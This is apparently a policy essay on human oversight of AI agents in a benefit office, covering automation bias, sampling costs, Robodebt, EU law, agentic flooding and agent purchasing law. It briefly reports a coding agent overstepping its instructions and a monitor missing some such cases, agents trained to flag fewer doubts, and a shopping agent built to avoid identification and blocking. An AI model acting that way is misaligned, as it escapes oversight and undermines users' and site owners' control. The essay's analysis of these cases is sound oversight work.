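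Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time went on the repair, so the gap does not prove that slower review would have caught more. Programming skill also seemed to matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though each of these groups had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this carries over to benefits, the office should choose reviewers who know the benefit rules well, even if they have rarely used an agent.

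A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. A new interface helped people find errors faster, but it did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident than before that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. One believed a log that recorded three items in a shopping basket when the browser showed two. A reviewer in the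 benefit office should therefore read the payslip before the agent's account of it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. If a caseworker can approve a draft with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the office is encouraging her to approve.

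People also differ in how readily they defer to AI systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often participants dropped their own answer to follow incorrect AI advice. The rate was 9.0% in the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but they differ from the public in many other ways. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems the system fails to mention, which is probably the greater danger in a benefit office.

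### What users of coding agents do

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests for permission. This does not prove that users are careless, since most requests may deserve approval. But people who approve almost every request get little practice at refusing one.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

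That may be a sensible way to supervise code, which a programmer can usually test and restore, but a caseworker has no quick way to test whether a refusal was wrong. The figures also come from the company that sells the product, and they do not show how many errors either group caught.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. As a machine takes over routine work, its operator practises less and follows events less closely, but must still handle the rare cases that the machine cannot, which tend to be the hardest.

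Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training on their approvals could produce agents that write smoother summaries and flag fewer doubts, which would make careful review even harder. They do not measure whether this happens.

Some evidence suggests that people lose skills when they rely on AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at four Polish centres. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. In a randomised experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*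 (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

Neither study followed people whose main job is to check an agent, so the claim about overseers is still an inference, and one result counts against it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the rise, but the result suggests that reviewers can improve, at least over an hour or two, if someone tells them what they missed.

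Mitchell and colleagues question the expectation that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent carries out a long plan that the person must follow as it unfolds. They partly accept the objection that better tools would help, but point out that no display can cure a reviewer's fatigue or give her knowledge she lacks.

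Their remedies fall into six groups, and a benefit office could use something from each:

- **Friction.** The caseworker records her own view of a difficult file before she sees the agent's draft.
- **Choice of decisions.** Software checks the sums and dates, so that people spend their attention on matters of judgement.
- **Monitoring of reviewers.** The office plants known errors among the files and counts how many the reviewers catch.
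- **Training.** Caseworkers regularly decide some files without the agent.
- **Workload.** Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- **Role design.** The office drops targets for the number of files approved and gives reviews to people who gain nothing from approval.

Mitchell and colleagues have not tested these measures as a package. They acknowledge that managers could use the monitoring data to discipline staff, and that reviewers who know what the office measures may slow down without reading more carefully. Automatic checks also miss errors. In Anthropic's own test, a second model it built to block risky actions by Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

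### What it costs to review every file

The benefit office cannot review everything, as this example shows. The inputs are invented, and an office should replace them with its own measurements. Suppose the agent prepares a decision in each of the month's 20,000 files, including those that a caseworker must sign, and 2% of its decisions are wrong, which makes 400 errors. Each reviewer has 120 hours a month for reviewing, after meetings, leave and breaks.

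| Arrangement | Hours a month | Reviewers | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes on every file, catching half the errors | 1,000 | About 8 | 200 | 200 |
| Thirty minutes on every file, catching 90% | 10,000 | About 83 | 360 | 40 |
| Thirty minutes on the 2,000 riskiest files, which contain 60% of the errors, catching 90% of those | 1,000 | About 8 | 216 | 184 |

Quick review still leaves 200 households with a wrong decision that a caseworker has approved, even though it seems efficient. Thorough review catches another 160 errors but takes 9,000 more hours, or about 56 hours per error. A rich city might fund that for refusals, but probably not for every grant.

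The third option does slightly better than quick review for the same hours, as long as the office can tell which files are risky. If those 2,000 files contain only 30% of the errors, it catches 108 errors. It also leaves 18,000 files unopened, and a new kind of error may well appear there.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which the table leaves out. If hurried reviewers wrongly change 1% of the 19,600 correct decisions, they add 196 errors and cancel almost all the benefit of quick review. The office should therefore measure how often reviewers overturn correct decisions, as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

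### How large a sample has to be

A random sample cannot replace these reviews, because 299 files out of 20,000 would contain only about six of the 400 errors. The office can use the sample to estimate how often the agent is wrong and then decide how much review the agent needs.

Suppose the office draws 299 files at random, checks each one thoroughly and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate were 1%, the chance that all 299 files were correct would be 0.99^299, or 4.95%. At any higher error rate, a clean sample would be less likely. The office can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. With 298 files the chance would be just over 5%, so 299 is the smallest sample that supports the claim. At thirty minutes a file, checking all 299 takes about 150 hours.

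An agent with an error rate of 2% would pass this test about once in 400 attempts, but one with an error rate of 0.5% would fail nearly four times in five. To allow for one error, the office needs 473 files. It has to choose the rule before it looks at the results, because an office that keeps adding files until the results look good will eventually pass a bad agent.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they notice half, a clean sample of 299 supports only the claim that the error rate is below 2%. The office can plant errors to estimate what share the reviewers notice, provided it removes them before any money moves.

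A good overall result can also hide serious harm to one group. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 applicants are self-employed, and the agent gets 10% of their files wrong and everyone else's right. It fails 100 households, yet the overall error rate is only 0.5%, so the claim of "below 1%" would be true. A random sample of 299 would include about 15 self-employed applicants, and the chance that the agent got all 15 of their files right is roughly one in five. Fifteen correct files would support only the claim that the group's error rate is below about 18%.

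To make the 1% claim about self-employed applicants, the office needs a separate sample of about 299 of their files, or slightly fewer because the group is small. Five such groups would require 1,495 files and about 750 hours of review, which would take six reviewers a month. Two reviewers could do the work in three months, but the office would then take longer to notice a problem. Refusals also need their own sample, since they are rarer than grants.

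### Control that people set in advance

People who cannot follow each of an agent's actions can still decide beforehand how it should act. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of her messages an hour. The agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a full diary. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, which she would never have chosen. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of the agent, and reviewing messages one at a time would not reveal the pattern.

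Baum and colleagues want her to write what they call a normative agenda before the agent starts. In it she sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her. She later inspects patterns in its work and revises the agenda, for instance by adding that students' requests take priority over journalists'. She still gives approvals and intervenes, but the agenda determines when.

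Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, reaches a similar conclusion about cities. He describes a hypothetical platform that runs traffic, energy and policing, and gradually moves investment towards neighbourhoods that already do well. Officials who check its outputs find no clear error, because the unfairness lies in the objectives set at the start. He therefore wants elected politicians to authorise the trade-offs before the system runs. An instruction to clear the benefit backlog carries a similar risk for people whose files take longest to process.

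One can question whether this kind of control is still human control, because nobody is deciding anything when the agent acts, and the person who wrote the agenda may never have imagined the case. A legislator is in the same position when a clerk applies a statute ten years after it passed, and few people would say that the legislator has no control. But a clerk can notice that a rule produces an absurd result and ask about it, while an agent may apply the rule 600 times before anyone checks.

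Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could create an illusion of control, in which an office files its agendas and inspection reports while the agent carries on as before. They think their conditions make the illusion easier to detect but do not prevent it. One condition is that if the person's reasons change, the agent's behaviour should change too. The office can test this by altering one line of the agenda in a test copy, running past files through it, and seeing whether the right decisions change. It can also count how often an inspection has led to a revision, and if none has after a year, the inspections are probably a formality.

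An agenda that passes these tests gives people real control over the agent's general policy, but it doesn't mean that anyone has judged a particular tenant's case, so a caseworker must still decide refusals. Baum and colleagues also limit their account to a single human principal and leave institutions for later work. In a benefit office, the council, the mayor and the head of the office may want different things from the agent. The council should adopt the agenda in public, for the same reason it adopts the appointment.

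### The Accountability Horizon

Some people doubt that anyone can properly answer for an agent that works closely with people. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem according to which this becomes impossible above a certain level of autonomy. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

1. Only those who helped to cause the outcome bear responsibility for it.
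2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one participant has a share that is more than trivial.
4. The shares add up to 100%.

One measure of an AI agent's autonomy, A, multiplies how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Both are numbers between 0 and 1. If there are several agents, A is the lowest of their products.

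The theorem applies only if people and agents form a feedback loop, in which an agent's output influences a person and her response influences the agent. Some outcomes arise from the loop as a whole, so only its members can bear responsibility for them under the first condition. People in the loop can predict less as the agents become more autonomous, and Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − A. A loop with n members can therefore carry at most n × (1 − A) of the responsibility under the second condition. The fourth condition fails if this total is less than 1, which happens when A exceeds 1 − 1/n. This threshold, with n as the size of the smallest loop, is called the Accountability Horizon.

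For one caseworker and one agent, n is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If A is 0.6, each can bear at most 40% of the responsibility, so at least 20% is borne by neither. More logs or audits do not help unless they also make the agent less autonomous. The theorem sets no limit on autonomy if there is no feedback, as when the agent drafts and the caseworker decides without influencing its next draft.

The algebra is simple, and the result depends almost entirely on the conditions and on the claim about foresight. The second condition is hard to accept. A driver who runs a red light may have a one-in-a-hundred chance of hitting someone, but if he does hit someone, no court would limit his responsibility to 1%. The fourth condition treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that one person's share reduces another's. Baum and colleagues reject this and maintain that a deployer and a provider can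 each be fully answerable for the same harm. Courts do something similar when they hold several defendants each liable for the whole loss.

The overall result of an agent's actions can also be predictable even when the individual actions are not. The head of the benefit office cannot say which files the agent will get wrong next month, but she can predict that there will be about 400 of them. She is therefore responsible for how she prepares for those errors.

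Being below the threshold does not guarantee that people bear all the responsibility, because the theorem allows AI agents to hold shares of it. If A is 0.4, a lone caseworker can bear at most 60%, and the agent has to take the rest. Nobody is accountable for the agent's share in Bovens's sense, since the agent has nothing to lose. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that they tested their result only on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which confirms that the model is consistent but not that it describes any real office. They suggest assigning responsibility to groups when no division among individuals works.

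The theorem is therefore a poor reason for a city to say that nobody can answer for its agent, but it usefully draws attention to feedback. If the benefit agent adjusts itself after every correction, a tired caseworker who wrongly approves a few drafts changes how the agent treats the next applicants, without anyone deciding that it should. The office can instead collect corrections for a month, have a senior caseworker check them, and require the same outside approval for any change to the agent's instructions as for its appointment.

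## Giving people notice, reasons and an appeal

Reviewers miss some errors however an office organises their work, and the tenant is often the person best placed to notice them because she knows, for example, what she earned in March. She can correct the office only if it tells her what it decided and why, and if her reply reaches someone who can change the decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people without giving them this chance to correct its errors.

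### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt's program, which used no AI, took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights of the year, and compared this average with what the person had declared to the benefits agency for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the program treated the difference as income the person had hidden.

Suppose a student earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. She then spends 13 fortnights out of work, truthfully declares no income, and receives the full benefit. Averaging her income over the year gives A$750 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$150, the program calculates that she was overpaid A$300 in each of the 13 fortnights, and she gets a demand for A$3,900 that she does not owe. The method is reliable only for people with steady incomes, but people who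 claim benefits often have casual or seasonal work.

Officials used to look for payslips or ask the employer before they claimed a debt. Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy and used an average of her income if she did not reply or had no proof. This shifted the burden of proof from the government to the recipient. The claims went back to the financial year 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. Someone might therefore need payslips from an employer that had closed years before. The first letters also left out the phone number of the team that handled the reviews.

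Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each.

### Why warnings and appeals did not stop it

Officials launched Robodebt despite the warning from government lawyers and kept ignoring advice about its legality. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government continued it for almost three more years.

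Many recipients appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases. But the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and each one bound the department only in that case, so the department could cancel one debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to the second tier, where a loss would have been public. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it to zero, which left the court with little to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained a ruling that November, after the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis.

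Outside watchdogs did not stop Robodebt either. In its report, the royal commission strongly criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

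The commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, recommended that departments that automate decisions explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to have decisions reviewed, and let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit automated decision-making.

In 2020 the government cancelled all debts based on averaging and settled a class action. The New Daily puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only about A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

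### What an AI agent would change

An agent could avoid the error behind the false debts. It could read the payslips, see that the student stopped working in June, and ask her or her employer about any gap before anyone mentioned a debt. Averaging was attractive in 2015 partly because these checks took so much staff time.

Other failures came from people's choices, and an office using an agent could repeat them. The agent would have no more legal authority than the averaging program had. If instructed to treat silence as an admission, it would do so in every file. A minister who had already budgeted for the savings would still have a reason to disregard legal advice.

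An agent could also make errors harder to expose. Robodebt made the same mistake everywhere, so anyone with old payslips could demonstrate it, and one court case could discredit the whole method. An agent may misread a bonus in one file and a tenancy agreement in the next, so finding one error doesn't expose the others. It can also write a fluent letter that cites the regulations and gives a plausible reason for a wrong decision, and many tenants would assume the office was right.

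### What European law gives an affected person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with her, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, she can still at least demand human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. A benefit office relies on the third exception, which requires the authorising law itself to provide suitable safeguards. A city should therefore check which safeguards that law contains before launching an agent.

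In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an office to avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker sign everything. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had calculated a score for a loan applicant before a lender turned her down. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. Otherwise, the agency could have said that the lender made the decision, and the lender could not have explained the score.

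The ruling concerned two separate companies, and the court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. Still, if caseworkers followed the agent's draft in 995 of 1,000 refusals, the office would struggle to show that people were making the decisions. The office should record how often caseworkers depart from the drafts and how long they spend on each file.

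People subject to such decisions can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (summarised in its *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. An organisation that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

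The benefit office can test whether a disputed fact changed the result by running the file again without it. It should run each version several times, because a language model may give different results for the same file. Suppose the disputed fact is a payment. If the agent proposes refusal in 20 of 20 runs with the payment and in none without it, the payment very probably explains the proposal. If it proposes refusal in about 12 of 20 runs either way, the payment does not explain the proposal, and a caseworker should assess the file from scratch.

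Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires public bodies to assess how most kinds of high-risk system may affect fundamental rights, and to do so before they start using them. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm those groups face, how people will oversee the system, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must also notify a regulator of the results. For benefit decisions, this duty applies from 2 December 2027, like the other postponed duties.

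An honest assessment of Robodebt would have identified casual workers as the group at risk. But the people who write such assessments often want the system to go ahead, and officials who ignored their own lawyers could also have ignored an assessment. An assessment also gives a tenant no remedy when the office gets her case wrong.

The EU is considering a November 2025 proposal from the European Commission to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal would also let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

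The member states' first compromise appeared to drop the new structure, a change that EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. A May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, describes Article 22 as a right again but seems to keep the point about contracts. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own position. The final wording is therefore open, and the present Article 22 still applies. The point about contracts would hardly matter to a benefit office, which needs authorisation by law in any case.

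### Reasons for a decision and explanations of a model

An explanation of a model describes how it generally turns data into results, while the reasons for a decision are the facts and the rule that justify a particular outcome. Suppose the office tells a tenant that its agent considers income, rent and household size, and gives most weight to income. This may be accurate, but it gives her nothing to dispute. If the office told her that it had counted her redundancy payment as income, she could dispute that.

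Robodebt shows that giving the reason alone may not be enough. A recipient could learn that her declared income did not match her tax records and still not see the mistake, unless she knew that the department had spread her annual income evenly over the year. So if a method has produced one of the facts in a decision, the tenant also needs a short account of that method. Auditors and tenants' associations need a fuller account so that they can look for errors that no single tenant could find. For many high-risk uses, Article 86 of the AI Act requires the deployer to explain, on request, both the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision.

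A caseworker who signs a refusal should take the reasons from evidence she has read, because the reasons in the agent's draft may not be the real ones. She should not sign the refusal if she cannot justify it without the agent's text.

### When applicants have agents too

Tenants can now use AI systems to understand the rules, assemble their documents and draft appeals. If welfare recipients in Australia's Robodebt scheme had had such help in 2016, thousands might have discovered how income averaging had produced their debts. But when appeals are easier to prepare, an office staffed to handle 300 a month may receive 900.

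In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. They define agents broadly, including ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

Schmitz and colleagues looked at 13 fields of government, such as benefits, courts and tax, in 12 countries. Language models searched for cases and coded them, and a human reviewer checked the results. From 2,288 candidate services, they kept 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to make, evidence that requests had changed, and a public claim by an official or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. Officials made this claim in 58 cases, and only outside sources made it in the other 26.

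The study therefore depends on other people's judgement of what caused each surge. An official may find AI a convenient explanation for a backlog, and some of the volumes began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Only 25 cases have figures over time. The method also misses any surge that nobody has publicly linked to AI. Schmitz and colleagues think flooding is probably widespread, but they accept that they cannot say how common it is or how much of it AI has caused.

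In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write text with little effort and usually handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. Some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that these claimants had become more likely to win.

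Their risk matrix separates the likelihood of flooding from its severity. Flooding is more likely if capable agents are widely available and can use the service's website, if applying used to take a lot of effort, and if a successful claim is valuable. It is more severe if the office has little spare capacity, must by law process every request, or has a budget that assumes many eligible people will never apply. Housing benefit meets most of these conditions, since it is valuable and requires many documents, and the office must decide every claim. Schmitz and colleagues built the matrix largely from theory and earlier surges, and have not tested whether it predicts flooding.

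Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the cases. They added friction in 14, made small changes to the service in 13 and introduced AI tools in 21. The table lists the main responses and how the benefit office could use each one.

| Response | Advantage | Drawback | In the benefit office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, such as fees, visits in person or caps on requests | Quick, and has worked in earlier surges | Deters poorer and less confident people most; a fee does not shorten a long letter | One open appeal per decision |
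| Smaller gains, through lower benefits, narrower eligibility or fines for failed claims | Still works as agents improve | Usually needs legislation and can defeat the purpose of the benefit | None |
| A redesigned service, with structured forms and digital identity | Often easier for applicants too | Can take years and new laws | A short form that asks which fact or rule is wrong |
| Agents that help process requests | Capacity can grow with demand | Legal limits, bias and dependence on a supplier | An agent groups appeals by disputed fact; people decide them |

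### What a fee would cost

A fee makes people consider whether an appeal is worth bringing. Without one, people can have AI agents file hopeless appeals with almost no effort or expense, and the resulting queue delays tenants with good cases. Whether preventing that delay justifies a fee depends on whom the fee deters.

Suppose the office refuses 3,000 applications a month, 300 of them wrongly, and each appeal takes two hours. All the figures below are invented.

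| Situation | Appeals a month | Staff hours | Wrongly refused households that appeal | Wrongly refused households that do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tenants had agents | 300 | 600 | 150 | 150 |
| Tenants have agents, no fee | 900 | 1,800 | 270 | 30 |
| Tenants have agents, and a fee halves all appeals | 450 | 900 | 135 | 165 |

With the fee, the office still gets more appeals than it did before tenants had agents, but fewer of the households it has wronged appeal. The result could be worse in practice, because a household that has wrongly lost help with its rent is probably less able to pay than most. Refunding the fee for successful appeals does not help someone who cannot pay it upfront. Schmitz and colleagues also point out that charging people to apply for welfare is illegal in many jurisdictions.

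Without a fee, the surge takes 1,200 extra hours a month and brings in another 120 wrongly refused households. If the caseworkers recognise all of these cases, that is ten hours for each error found, compared with about 56 for the thorough review of every file. Letting tenants use agents to appeal may be a fairly efficient way to find mistakes. The city still has to pay for about ten more reviewers and should budget for them before the launch, because a surge builds faster than the city can hire.

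Some restrictions on appeals do little harm to people with good claims. Allowing only one open appeal per decision stops an agent from filing the same appeal 50 times. Checking the tenant's identity stops strangers from appealing in her name, and does her little harm as long as she can prove who she is at a desk or by phone if she has no digital identity.

The EU governments' position on the GDPR is similarly narrow on requests for personal data. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), an organisation could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many nearly identical requests solely to cause harm. A benefit office should never reject an appeal just because an AI system wrote it, but it may ask the tenant to confirm that the facts are true.

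### A notice and an appeal route

The following notice is for a tenant whose application a caseworker has refused. The regulation and the amounts are invented.

> We have refused your 3 March application for housing benefit. Under regulation 14, a household of your size can receive the benefit if its income is no more than €1,900 a month. We counted €2,650 for February: €1,450 in wages, shown on your payslip, and €1,200 that your former employer paid you on 20 February, shown on your bank statement. We treated the €1,200 as wages. If it was redundancy pay, we should not have counted it, and you would receive €310 a month. A letter from the employer would show this. If you cannot get one, tell us and we will ask the employer. An AI agent read your documents and drafted a decision. Marta Novak, a caseworker, checked the payslip and the bank statement and made the decision. You can ask for a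 free copy of the documents, the draft and any changes she made to it. You can appeal within one month of the date of this letter. Appealing is free, and you can do it online, by post, at our desk or by calling the number below, where a person will answer. Tell us which fact or rule you think we got wrong. A few lines are enough. An adviser, a friend or an AI system may help you, but please check that the facts are true. If you could lose your home while you wait, call us today and ask for an emergency payment.

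The notice shows her the disputed amount and where the office found it. Under it, the office is also responsible for finding evidence she cannot get, a job that Robodebt placed on the recipient. Letters to households that receive a grant need to include the same calculation, because a tenant who gets €200 instead of €310 has hardly any other way to notice the shortfall.

The appeal then follows four steps:

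1. The office confirms receipt the same day. If the tenant could lose her home, a caseworker decides on an emergency payment within two working days. If the dispute is about money the office wants back, it stops collecting until the appeal is over.
2. A caseworker who took no part in the refusal reads the appeal and the evidence before she opens the agent's draft. She decides within 14 days and writes her own reasons.
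3. If she upholds the refusal, the tenant can go to an independent tribunal by ticking a box on the reply. The office sends the file, so the tenant does not have to make her case from the beginning.
4. Every month, the office groups the successful appeals by cause. If several tenants won because the agent had treated redundancy pay as wages, the office reopens every refusal that involved such a payment, including those of tenants who never appealed.

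The council should add a rule for cases the office loses at the tribunal. If the tribunal rejects a method, the office would have one month to either appeal to a court whose ruling will bind it or stop using the method in all its files. It would also have to publish the tribunal's decision without the tenant's name and send it to the auditor. The Australian department had no such rule, so it could treat each loss as applying only to one person's debt.

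## Letting agents buy, sell and bargain for people

If a tenant asks her shopping agent for a washing machine under €400 that fits a 55-centimetre gap, and it orders one that is 60 centimetres wide, she has to rely on contract law and the shop's returns policy. She would be entitled to reasons and an appeal if the benefit office refused her application.

### When an agent's purchase binds its user

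In the United States, a person whose AI agent buys something is probably bound by the purchase. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. The Act's official comments treat such a program as a tool, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that would act more independently and left the courts to adapt the law to them.

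Section 14 stops the tenant from arguing that there was no contract because no human agreed to it. It does not settle what happens when the agent ignores her instructions. If a human buyer with a limit of €400 signs for €4,000, the purchase binds his employer only if the employer gave the seller reason to think he had the authority. The comments describe an agent as a tool, and a tool has no authority to exceed, so a court that took them literally might make the user pay for every error. Courts have hardly begun to consider this for AI agents.

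UETA lets a person cancel an order if she made a mistake when dealing with a shop's automated system, such as typing 11 instead of 1. She can do this only if the system gave her no chance to correct the error, and she must report it promptly and return the goods unused. But the rule covers errors the person makes herself, so it might not apply when her own agent made the mistake.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), a United Nations text that countries may adopt, deals more directly with actions the user did not expect. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other side may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known this. This exception would not help the tenant with the 60-centimetre machine,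 because the shop cannot know the size of her kitchen, but it might help her if the agent ordered 40 machines for a small flat.

It is harder to say what the other side "knew" when it is also a program. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led a trading program owned by the firm B2C2 to sell at about 250 times the market price. The program used a fallback price that its programmer had set for when market data was missing. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program. They found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, so the trades stood. Lord Mance dissented, arguing that any honest trader who saw such prices would have recognised an error. The majority's test would be hard to apply to a language-model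 agent, because no programmer chooses its prices in advance.

For ordinary purchases, a right to return the goods is more useful than any of these doctrines. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though not from custom-made goods or tickets for a particular date. US federal law has no general equivalent for online shopping. A user can reasonably let an agent buy things she can return, up to a spending limit, and have it ask her before booking a flight. She should not count on compensation from the agent's provider if the agent makes a mistake, because the provider's terms may limit what it owes her. Air Canada had to pay for its own chatbot's mistake, but that chatbot was acting for the seller rather than the buyer.

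### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent can buy from an online shop only if it can access the website, and Amazon has tried to keep other companies' agents out. In 2025 Perplexity, an AI startup, released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site.

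Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow this. Perplexity decided not to use a user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of evading identification and putting customers' data at risk. It sued on 4 November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

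In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while a case continues, after indicating that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the ban never took effect because the appeals court paused it.

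On 4 August three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, so only a person or an organisation can commit the offence, and the Assistant is a tool. Smith also reasoned that to access a computer means to enter it. Perplexity's servers exchange only screenshots and instructions with the user's browser and never communicate directly with Amazon's servers, so on this reading the user enters Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

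Amazon relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept generating messages on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith answered that the court in that case had only assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers. He added that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access, and that courts must read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour.

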